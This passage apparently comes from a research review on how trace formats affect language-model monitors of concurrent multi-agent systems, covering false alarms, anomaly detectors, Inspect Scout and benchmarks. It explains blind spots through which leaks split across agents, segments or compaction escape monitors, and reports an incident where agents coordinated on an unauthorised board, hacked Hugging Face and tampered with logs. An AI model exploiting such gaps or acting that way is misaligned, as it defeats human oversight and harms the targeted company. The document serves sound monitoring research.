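| Wrong tool | A call went to a different tool | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong agent | A task went to a different agent | 3 | 10 |
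| Context overflow | An oversized response entered the model's context | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted output | A tool's response had altered content | 5 | 4 |
| Guardrail bypass | A safety check passed a request it should have blocked | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | Nothing | 24 | 22 |

The models did well when a span had an error status and badly on most other faults. More than half of DeepSeek's correct answers came from the first two rows. Over all ten faults, its first choice was right 24.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The smaller Qwen models scored between 13.6% and 19.2%. On the 225 traces where the fault had a definite location, DeepSeek's first choice of component was right 31% of the time, and it got both the fault and the component right 22% of the time.

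The guardrail bypass is the closest of these faults to what a misconduct monitor has to catch, and the models nearly always missed it. The trace records that the check passed, just as it would for a legitimate approval. To see the problem, a monitor must know the policy, which a better layout wouldn't supply, and judge that the request broke it.

Both models rarely called a clean run faulty, which is encouraging for monitoring. Zhang and colleagues score whether a model named the right fault, not whether it noticed that something was wrong, so the results don't give a simple detection rate.

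Giving the model a clean run of the same input helped with some faults. With Qwen3-14B, the share of context overflows that appeared among the model's first three answers rose by 55 percentage points, and the share of slow tools rose by 35, but the clean run didn't help with the guardrail bypass. A monitor of live agents will rarely have such a run.

#### Full JSON and one line per span

The models in the table read a shortened trace with one line per span. Each line gives the span's identifier, type, name, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and the beginning of its output. Each line omits the span's parent and start time, so the shortened trace is closer to an event table than to a tree.

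DeepSeek also read the full JSON traces, which used about 14 times as many tokens and cost 8.6 times as much. Its first choice was right in 54 of 250 faulty traces with the JSON and 62 with the short version. Its first three choices included the right answer 36.0% of the time with the JSON and 34.0% with the short version. When the researchers repeated a run, DeepSeek changed 48% of its first choices, though its total score stayed nearly the same. The differences between the formats are too small to favour either.

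Both conditions used one model call per trace, so extra calls can't affect this comparison. But the formats differ in length and content, and the benefit of a shorter input could hide a loss from the missing details. Still, the result shows that a much smaller table can do about as well for these faults. Making a fact explicit isn't always enough, though. The short version counts identical calls, but DeepSeek included the loop among its first three answers in only 2 of 25 cases.

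### Spans that overlap in time

A parent span nearly always overlaps with its children because it stays open while they run, so this overlap doesn't show that agents worked concurrently. The relevant overlap is between separate branches, such as those of A and B.

Zhang and colleagues' book-writing application drafts chapters concurrently. It accounts for 55 of the 275 traces, and five of those 55 are clean. The results combine all five applications and aren't broken down by overlap, so they don't show whether concurrent work made diagnosis harder. The short format would also make overlap difficult to see, because it gives each span's duration but not its start time. Two chapters that each took 130 seconds look the same whether the agents wrote them at the same time or one after the other.

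Concurrency could make slow delegations harder to recognise. A delegation span includes all the receiving agent's work, which varies from run to run. With a 15-second delay added, these spans ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the clean runs. If another agent was still working during the delay, the whole run might not take longer either.

In TRAIL's GAIA traces, a manager delegates to a search agent, while its SWE-bench traces involve only one agent. Neither Deshpande and colleagues nor Madvil and colleagues report results for overlapping branches. Atla mentions that a model call can start several tools at once, but its published test doesn't examine such cases separately.

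An evaluator could get a first answer from existing records. They could use the spans' start and end times to find pairs of branches that overlap, excluding parent-child pairs, and then compare a monitor's errors on runs with and without such overlaps. Longer runs are more likely to contain overlaps, so the comparison would have to match runs by length. A stronger test would run the same tasks twice, once with the agents working at the same time and once with them taking turns, and inject the same fault in both runs.

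## Experiments on detecting misconduct and anomalies

Most of the experiments so far used only runs that contained a fault. A monitor reads mostly harmless runs, so a method that locates faults well can still make a bad monitor if it often flags harmless ones.

### Hit rates and false alarms

The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful runs that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Suppose a company runs its agents 10,000 times and 100 of those runs leak a secret. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

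| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Leaks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Same monitor, quicker to flag | 98% | 31% | 98 | 3,069 | 3% |
| Better monitor | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The first monitor's flags would be right 90% of the time on a test set in which half the runs leaked, but they are right only 8% of the time in this company.

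Signal detection theory separates how well a monitor tells harmful runs from harmless ones (its sensitivity, d') from how readily it flags a run (its criterion, c):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A negative c means the monitor is biased towards flagging. The first two monitors in the table both have a d' of about 2.6, but c is 0 for the first and −0.8 for the second. The third has a d' of 3.6. A new input format is a real improvement only if it raises d', because an evaluator can often change c by asking the monitor to be more or less strict.

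Low base rates are a problem in practice too. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and at realistic failure rates only 6% to 25% of its flags were correct. They recommend using it to rank runs for human review. Some faults are much more common, though. Khan ran the detectors from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* on 300 sessions with GPT-4o agents. One anomaly appeared in 1% of sessions where agents strictly took turns and in all sessions where two agents had to read the same data before either wrote.

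Small tests can hide a high false-alarm rate. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), language models read transcripts of agents that secretly counted cards together. Given a description of what to look for, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 19 of 20 colluding runs but flagged nine honest ones. When it was also given examples, it caught all 20 and flagged no honest runs. But no false alarms in 20 honest runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. An evaluator would need about 300 harmless runs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%.

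The harmless runs also have to resemble the harmful ones. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) criticises earlier tests of monitors that read agents' internal activity because every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a monitor could do well by detecting the instruction alone. The paper adds agents that receive the instruction but refuse. A test based on the running example would need harmless runs in which A reads the secret and B sends an email, but nothing passes between them.

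False alarms also add up when a monitor judges a run in pieces, as the span-by-span systems in the previous section do. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) flagged a whole trace if any step raised an alarm, and false-alarm rates ranged from 3% for the best monitor to 82% for the worst.

### Detailed traces and false alarms

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether a detailed account of an AI system's work makes another model too trusting. They used 19 tasks based on restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. An assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets every criterion or fails exactly one. The monitor, called an overseer in the paper, sees the request, the candidates, some reviews and the recommendation, which it must accept or reject.

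They varied the trace, which was the assistant's account of how it chose:

- no trace
- a four-step summary
- a detailed account that claims to have checked each criterion
- the detailed account plus a claim to have rechecked one criterion, which is false when the recommendation is wrong

They also varied whether each review had a label naming its restaurant. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgements.

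The overseers caught nearly every wrong recommendation. Across all conditions, the hit rate was 99.3% without a trace and 100% with either of the longest ones, and 98% of the hits named the right criterion. But some overseers rejected many more correct recommendations when the trace was more detailed. The table gives false-alarm rates without a trace and with the longest one:

| Overseer | Reviews without labels | Reviews with labels |
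|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% to 96% | 25% to 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% to 75% | 26% to 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% to 58% | 5% to 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% to 30% | little change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% to 37% | no change |

Without labels, the overseers told good recommendations from bad about as well as they did with labels (average d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7), but they rejected more of both (average c fell from −0.94 to −1.58). The two Claude models' false alarms rose by 8 and 11 points without labels, but each figure rests on only 57 judgements, so the rises could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues treat both models as unaffected.

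Length doesn't fully explain the effect. Qwen's false-alarm rate was 98% with the detailed trace and 96% with the longer one that claimed an extra check. Chen and colleagues think that a trace with more claims gives the overseer more to confirm, and that some overseers treat anything they can't confirm as wrong. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons for false alarms were that the overseer couldn't match a review to a restaurant. Labels eliminated this problem. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed some criterion.

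Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so the confidence scores did not help identify wrong rejections.

When errors are rarer, a few extra hits are less likely to justify the added false alarms. Without labels, moving from no trace to a detailed one reduced misses from 1.4% to 0% and raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the test, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1% are wrong, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful.

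#### The warning for graph prompts

Chen and colleagues didn't test graphs or agent logs, so the parallel is loose. But a graph that a language model has annotated, such as Bakish and colleagues' influence graph, can contain many claims that the monitor can't easily check. A monitor might reject a harmless run because it can't confirm all of them. A list of edges that a program took directly from the log contains fewer such claims and may carry less risk.

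The result for labels is more encouraging. Naming the restaurant in each review is much like naming the agent and source of each event in a table. But the labels also gave the overseer facts it didn't otherwise have, so the experiment didn't test layout alone. Since the overseers caught nearly every error anyway, it also couldn't show whether a better format helps them catch more.

Instructions can also shift a monitor's threshold for flagging misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless responses to the same requests. Asking the monitor to quote evidence reduced misses on safety violations but sharply raised false alarms. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss and false-alarm rates was −0.54). A monitor that has to cite a suspicious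 path in a graph might likewise find one in a harmless run.

### Comparing a run with normal ones

Another approach is to learn what normal runs look like and flag any that differ. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a system that does this for an agent's tool calls, in three stages:

1. From past normal runs, a program assigns each tool to a level, so that tools on higher levels come first. Tools on the same level can occur in either order. A clinic agent, for example, may consult orthopedics before psychiatry or the reverse.
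2. The program splits each run into short units with one tool from each level. A language model then summarises the conditions for each kind of unit, such as knee or arm pain for a visit to orthopedics.
3. For a new run, the program checks whether every unit has appeared before. If so, a language model checks whether the conditions hold.

The language model never sees the levels as a graph or tree. They determine which conditions it compares, and code checks the order.

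Liu and colleagues tested the system on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences of tool calls, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as back pain leading to psychiatry. They report precision and recall, from which one can work out the false-alarm rates if each test had 300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs, as the figures suggest. Each cell gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate:

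| Model | Clinic, plain judge | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, plain judge | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 76%, 52% | 93%, 36% | 35%, 1% | 71%, 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78%, 2% | 97%, 8% | 49%, 2% | 93%, 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58%, 16% | 94%, 16% | 39%, 5% | 86%, 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82%, 12% | 97%, 9% | 75%, 3% | 93%, 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78%, 5% | 96%, 3% | 76%, 4% | 93%, 7% |

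TraceAegis raised the hit rate in all ten comparisons. False alarms rose in five, but d' improved in eight, so the system usually did more than make the judge stricter. The two exceptions were on the purchasing agent, where d' stayed the same for Qwen and fell for Gemma.

Extra false alarms matter most when anomalies are rare. If 1% of the clinic's runs were abnormal, 28% of the plain GPT-OSS judge's flags would be correct, compared with 11% of TraceAegis's, although TraceAegis would catch more anomalies.

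TraceAegis also uses information about each agent's normal runs, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether the plain judges saw any such runs. The ablation is better evidence that the units help. When GPT-OSS summarised the conditions from whole runs instead of units, its F1 score on the clinic agent fell from 0.948 to 0.499, well below the plain judge's 0.865. Summarising whole runs combined several kinds of medical visit into one confused rule.

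The traces come from single agents. With concurrent agents, the levels could lead TraceAegis to combine actions by different agents into one unit. Suppose the normal runs of the running example occurred in the orders a1, b1, a2, b2 and b1, a1, b2, a2. TraceAegis would put a1 and b1 on one level and a2 and b2 on the next, then form units by pairing each action on the first level with each on the second. One unit would be "read the secret file, then send the email", although neither agent did both. If one agent later did both in that order, the run would pass the check on order.

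#### Anomalies in multi-agent runs

LumiMAS, the system by Solomon and colleagues, uses autoencoders instead of rules. These neural networks learn to compress and reconstruct data from normal runs, so a new run that they reconstruct badly is probably unusual. One network takes measurements such as duration and token counts, a second takes numerical summaries of what the agents' models wrote, and a third combines them.

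Solomon and colleagues compared the combined network with GPT-4o, which judged each agent's input and output. Half of the 200 test runs for each application were anomalous. Each cell again gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate:

| Problem | GPT-4o judge | Combined network |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 21%, 6% | 65%, 12% |
| Bias | 93%, 11% | 65%, 33% |
| Malicious instructions from the user | 90%, 49% | 84%, 24% |
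| Malicious instructions on a web page | 97%, 87% | 94%, 6% |
| Poisoned memory | 89%, 30% | 61%, 65% |

The judge caught nearly all the web-page attacks, but it also flagged 87% of the harmless runs. These attacks kept an agent busy with deceptive links, which changed the pattern of events enough for the network to detect. LogBERT, another detector that reads the sequence of events, caught 97% of them and flagged 5% of the harmless runs. The judge was much better at detecting bias and poisoned memory, where the problem lies in the text.

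After a network flags a run, a language model classifies the problem or labels the run benign. This step reduced false alarms by about 60% on average. The networks took less than a tenth of a second per run, so the slower language model only had to read the runs they flagged.

These results support combining a detector with a language model, but the language model received no graph. The networks read events in time order, and in a concurrent run, harmless timing changes could make that order look unusual unless the training runs covered them. Solomon and colleagues also chose the network's threshold to maximize the F1 score on a set in which half the runs were anomalous. If anomalies are rare, that threshold will probably flag too many runs.

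### Filtering a run with a tree

A filter can also select parts of a run for the language model to read. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which selects them using a tree of the calls between steps. Its autoencoder, trained on successful runs, combines each step's text with information from the steps beneath it in the tree.

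In a new run, DuoTrace measures how badly the network reconstructs each step v and standardises the result within the run to get Z(v). It then ranks the steps by

R(v) = Z(v) + α max(0, Z(v) − Z(parent of v)).

The second term, weighted by α, raises the rank of any step that looks more unusual than the step that called it. DuoTrace keeps the top 20% of steps, along with their parents and children, and passes their text and connecting edges to a language model.

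The tree therefore has two uses. The network uses it to choose the evidence, and the language model sees the part that remains.

DuoTrace improved agent accuracy on Who&When by 11.2 percentage points (about 21% in relative terms) and step accuracy by 7.7 points (about 26%), averaged over six attribution methods. The paper labels the percentage-point gains as percentages.

Tests of the network support using the tree to choose evidence. Qwen3.5-plus read the steps that each network selected. On the shorter, algorithm-generated runs, step accuracy was 46.0% with the tree network and 31.7% with a network that processed the steps as a sequence. It was 38.1% without any filter, so a poor filter can lower accuracy. The tests don't show whether the edges help the language model, because no condition gave it the same steps without the edges.

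Much of the diagnosis may happen before the language model reads anything. On the algorithm-generated runs, the network's top 20% of steps included the labelled step 98.4% of the time. Runs average about nine steps, so the top 20% is about two steps. Picking one of the two at random would be right roughly half the time, which roughly matches or beats five of the six methods after filtering. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the network's first choice was right.

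DuoTrace can't yet act as a monitor. It standardises scores within each run, so it always selects the most unusual 20%, even if nothing went wrong. All the Who&When runs had failed, so they don't show how it would handle successful ones. DuoTrace's tree also can't represent a step with two parents, such as a planner merging reports from A and B, without duplicating the step. When the developers tested it on runs of this kind, GPT-5's step accuracy rose from 28.6% to 42.9%, but the percentages suggest there were only 21 runs, in which case the gain was three more correct answers.

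A detector can fail even when it has access to a graph. On *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures, a general-purpose graph anomaly detector scored below random choice.

### The same run with and without a graph

*EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, comes close to directly comparing graphs with flat transcripts. An auditing agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol examined the same 100 multi-agent runs in three conditions: with an annotated graph of the agents' interactions, with only the graph's connections, and with no graph. In every condition, the agent also had the raw records, company documents and other search tools.

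With only the connections, the auditor read about 279,000 input tokens per run, 21.9% fewer than the roughly 357,000 it read with no graph. The graph apparently helped it navigate the records. But an auditor can also read less because it overlooks evidence, so the lower count doesn't show that it judged better. The experiment doesn't directly give hit and false-alarm rates, because the auditor writes open-ended findings instead of a verdict on each run. It also tests the graph only as an addition to the transcript, not as a replacement.

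*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) compared graphs with raw event records in computer security, where many programs run at once. It gave gpt-oss-120B events from an operating system's kernel and asked it to rank the attack techniques they might show. The model did better with a reduced graph of which program started which than with the raw events in time order. A full dependency graph also beat the raw events, but it was so long that the model returned nothing in up to 49.76% of cases. Some of the reduced graph's advantage may therefore come from being shorter.

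Accuracy also depends on which events the graph links. *AgentTracer* (2026) traces attacks in which planted text redirects an agent. In 91% of 100 cases, it found where the attack entered. When the developers replaced its graph with one that joined each tool call to the next in time, the figure fell to 74%, because the new graph missed links between attack steps and added unrelated ones. In a concurrent run, such a graph would also link unrelated agents. All 100 cases were attacks, so the test did not measure false alarms.

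A model can also do worse with a graph than with a flat record. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), several agents recorded what they saw and heard in a clip, and a language model judged the clip from their observations. The model was more accurate when it read all the observations as flat text than when it explored them as a graph with tools. The tools returned fragments without enough context, and the model often stopped early. But exploring a graph helped Opus 5 locate faults in Bakish and colleagues' experiment. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since a model can find one convincing fault in a failed run with less reading than it needs to confirm that a run is harmless.

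## How tools and investigators present parallel runs

People who run or investigate parallel agents already have to get long records into a model's prompt. Several of their tools organise the record in a tree or table but then give the model a flat list of messages or a short summary. These choices show what people have found workable, but they don't show which format makes a monitor most accurate.

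### Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for analysing agents' transcripts. Meridian Labs built it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. A user writes a question, such as "Did the agent exhibit any harmful behavior?", and a language model answers it for each transcript.

By default, Scout gives the model a run as one list of messages. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* explains that this doesn't suit coding tools such as Claude Code, whose sessions often run several subagents in parallel and can use tens of millions of tokens. If a user turns on timelines for these sessions, Scout builds a span tree from the run's events, and the model reads each agent's conversation separately.

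According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the standard prompt contains a list of numbered messages and an instruction to cite the numbers that support the answer. Scout uses the tree to divide the record, but the prompt doesn't include it, so the model reads one agent's part as a flat transcript. This works well for an agent that does one thing at a time, because its messages have a real order. The citations also let a person check the answer.

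A depth setting controls which conversations the model reads. For the running example, the options are:

| Depth | Conversations the model reads |
|---|---|
| 1 | The planner's, including whatever A and B reported back |
| 2 | The planner's, A's and B's, in three separate prompts |
| No limit (the default) | The same three, plus those of any agents that A or B started |

These settings are from the May 2026 documentation and may have changed. Meridian Labs (2026) redefined depth on 6 May to count only the levels of the tree that Scout would scan.

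#### The running example in Scout

In the original run, the model that reads B's conversation never sees A's secret file, so a false alarm is unlikely. If A itself had emailed the secret, the model reading A's conversation could find and cite both the read and the email.

In the variant where B reads A's summary, each conversation can look harmless:

| Conversation | What it contains | What could reveal the leak |
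|---|---|---|
| Planner | Starts A and B, then receives their reports | Reports that mention both the secret and the email |
| A | Reads merger_plan.txt and writes summary.txt | Nothing, since A was allowed to do both |
| B | Finds Reyes, reads summary.txt and sends the email | Text in the summary that is clearly confidential |

Scout collects the three answers in one set of results but doesn't combine them. A user could get three "no" answers, each reasonable for its own conversation, even though A and B together leaked the secret. Other systems that judge spans separately have the same problem. The planner's conversation may reveal the leak, but only if A and B describe their work in enough detail.

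A developer could add the missing step, because Scout accepts custom scanners and can return structured answers. The model could list the files each agent read and wrote and flag the sensitive ones. A program could then detect that summary.txt appears in both lists and send A's and B's conversations to a model together.

#### Settings that can hide evidence

Similar gaps can occur within one agent's work. If a conversation is too long for the scanning model, Scout splits it into segments, which the model reads separately. An agent could read a secret in the first segment and email it in the last, and neither segment might look harmful by itself. For a yes-or-no question, the combined answer is "yes" if any segment gets a "yes", so false alarms can add up across segments, as they do across spans.

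Agent software also shortens long conversations by summarising or trimming earlier messages, a process called compaction. By default, Scout restores the removed messages, so the scanning model can see messages that were no longer in the agent's context. A user can instead show the model only the messages after the last compaction, but the model may then miss that the agent read a secret file earlier. To judge what the agent knew when it sent an email, a monitor needs the full conversation and the points where compaction occurred.

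Two other defaults affect whether Scout can detect misconduct. Scout leaves out system messages, the standing instructions that a developer gives an agent. If B's system message bans emails about mergers, the scanning model won't see the ban unless the user changes this setting or puts the rule in the question. Scout also skips helper agents that take a single turn and have different instructions from the main agent, such as one that checks commands before they run. If the helper wrongly approves a command, the model can still see the command in the main agent's conversation, but it doesn't examine the helper's conversation.

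UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends seven steps, from defining the purpose of the analysis to using the results. They include reading some transcripts by hand and comparing the model's answers with human labels. The guide doesn't discuss parallel agents, which need some labels that cover the whole run. If people label only one conversation at a time, they may call A and B harmless for the same reason the model does, and the scanner will appear accurate.

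### OpenAI's macro-evaluation example

OpenAI has published an example of "macro evals", which look for problems that recur across many runs. The example simulates 1,000 orders for electric cars, in which an orchestrator works with specialist agents in areas such as pricing and supply. The records for 992 of the orders are complete enough to analyse.

An evaluation tool has already graded each run on five questions, such as whether the final decision was sound. The rest of the process changes the form of the record several times:

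1. A program turns the logs into one table of runs and another of events.
2. It writes a compact text summary of each run, with the type of order, the handoffs between agents, the problems found and the outcome.
3. It converts the summaries of runs with signs of trouble into lists of numbers and groups the similar ones.
4. For one group, it builds graphs of the events and searches backwards from a visible problem, such as a failed review.

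In the last step, the program scores each earlier event as a possible place to start investigating:

score = 0.4 × proximity + 0.3 × frequency + 0.2 × bridge + 0.1 × role.

In the score, proximity measures how close an event is to the visible problem, and frequency measures how often it recurs in similar runs. The bridge value is higher for events that connect parts of the graph, and the role value is higher for agents or tools whose job relates to the problem. A program, not a language model, searches this graph. OpenAI warns that the score doesn't prove causality and is meant to help people decide what to inspect first.

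The warning matters more for concurrent agents because the graph links events by time as well as by handoffs and tool calls. In the original running example, the program could give A's summary a high score for its proximity to the email, even though B never saw the summary.

The analysis could miss a leak that happened only once, as the process-mining summaries could. With a large set of runs, a group needs at least 24 similar runs by default, and the analysis includes only runs that already show some sign of trouble.

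### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how the agents had worked together. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another research organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

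About 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to work independently, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, as Shivam reported in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. Around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Reading eight hours a day for all six days, the three investigators would have had about seven seconds for each message or file, with no time left for the agents' own transcripts.

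They therefore relied heavily on a language model. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had cooperated in the hacks. The investigators wrote in their report that a manual analysis was "completely infeasible" in the time they had, but also that agents are unreliable at this kind of work. They didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but expects that to change with future models.

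The investigators also examined the transcripts of a sample of 30 agents. One agent had become a major coordinator, and they estimated that it posted about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Agents that received its assignments often delegated parts of them to others. Nine of the 30 agents had received work that originated with the coordinator in this way.

Tracing that work means following a chain of assignments, like the edges of a dependency graph. A list of the coordinator's own messages would miss agents that received its work through other agents. The sample is small, though, and if the investigators chose it at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

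The records may also be unreliable. Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026) mentions that agents tried to tamper with logs. A secondary account, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Changing the layout can't correct a false record, so a monitor needs logs that the agents can't alter.

#### Why a span tree can miss a shared board

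The agents worked in separate evaluation runs. A tracing tool normally gives each run its own span tree, and no parent span connects the trees. Here is a version of the running example in which A and B are in separate runs and communicate through a board:

```
run 1
  agent A
    read_file merger_plan.txt (secret)
    post_message to board

run 2
  agent B
    read_messages from board
    send_email to Reyes
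```

As with the shared file, nesting doesn't connect A's post to B's read. A link would, but only if the software records which post B received. When agents find a channel that nobody intended, developers are unlikely to have set up such links. Scout's timelines have the same limit because Scout builds each one from a single transcript.

Sorting the board's messages by time shows when agents posted but not what each agent read. A server log that listed the posts returned by each read would let a program draw the missing edges. An agent that opens a page of 200 posts would add 200 edges, each only a possible influence, so it would be better to start with assignments addressed to a particular agent.

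A monitor that reads one agent's transcript at a time could still detect a problem. Mother Jones reported that one agent's recorded reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". The monitor could flag that line, but it would need the other agents' records to determine who gave the orders and how many agents followed them.

### Two benchmarks with concurrent runs

Two recent benchmarks contain truly concurrent runs. Both test agents, not monitors, but researchers could reuse their tasks to compare input formats.

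*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how a main agent responds when subagents' results arrive while it is still working. The benchmark has 200 tasks with 621 initial subtasks, and up to three subagents work at once. Nine agents attempted every task three times with results arriving one at a time, and their average task success over these 5,400 runs was 26.0%. When all the results arrived together at the end, average success was 29.7%.

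In one task, subagent A reports that a program passes its tests, but subagent B then changes the code. A's report doesn't apply to the new version, and no agent sends a message saying so. A monitor would have to check which version A tested, just as it must check whether a security scan covers the code that an agent pushes.

Zeng and colleagues control when subagents' results reach the main agent, but they don't report how much the subagents' work overlaps. A program holds each result until certain conditions are met, such as the main agent having received another result, or until a time limit expires. The logs record when each result enters the main agent's input, so a monitor could distinguish results the main agent had received from those that were finished but not yet delivered.

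Each task also has a hidden list of the changes the main agent must make, the work it must preserve and the changes it must avoid. An evaluator could use these lists to check a monitor's verdicts. But the lists mostly cover mistakes rather than misconduct, and the subagents have separate workspaces, so the tasks don't test for leaks through a shared folder.

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, test how well a model directs a team of subagents. The benchmark has eight kinds of task with 50 examples each, 400 in total, and two measures of concurrency:

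- The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, weighted by time and ignoring periods when none are running.
- The parallelism gain is the total time spent on model and tool calls, divided by the time the whole run took.

In the running example, agents A and B run together for seven seconds, and then B runs alone for two, so the parallelism rate is (2 × 7 + 1 × 2) / 9, or about 1.8. The whole run lasts ten seconds, so if A and B were making model or tool calls throughout and the planner's own calls took one second, the gain would be (7 + 9 + 1) / 10 = 1.7.

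Gao and colleagues also had a language model judge how well the main agent divided the work, delegated it and combined the results. Its scores correlated fairly well with a person's (0.68 to 0.79). This is some evidence that a model can judge a concurrent run, but the judge assessed only the main agent and didn't have to decide whether one subagent had influenced another. Gao and colleagues didn't compare input formats either.

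Neither of their concurrency measures shows how many pairs of events are unordered. With the times given earlier, the parallelism rate is the same whether or not B reads A's summary. In the original run, 4 of the 10 pairs of events have no order that matters. When B reads the summary, only 2 of 15 pairs are unordered, because everything A did now comes before the email. An experiment on monitors could report the share of unordered pairs as well as the parallelism rate, because a graph can remove more false order when more pairs are unordered.
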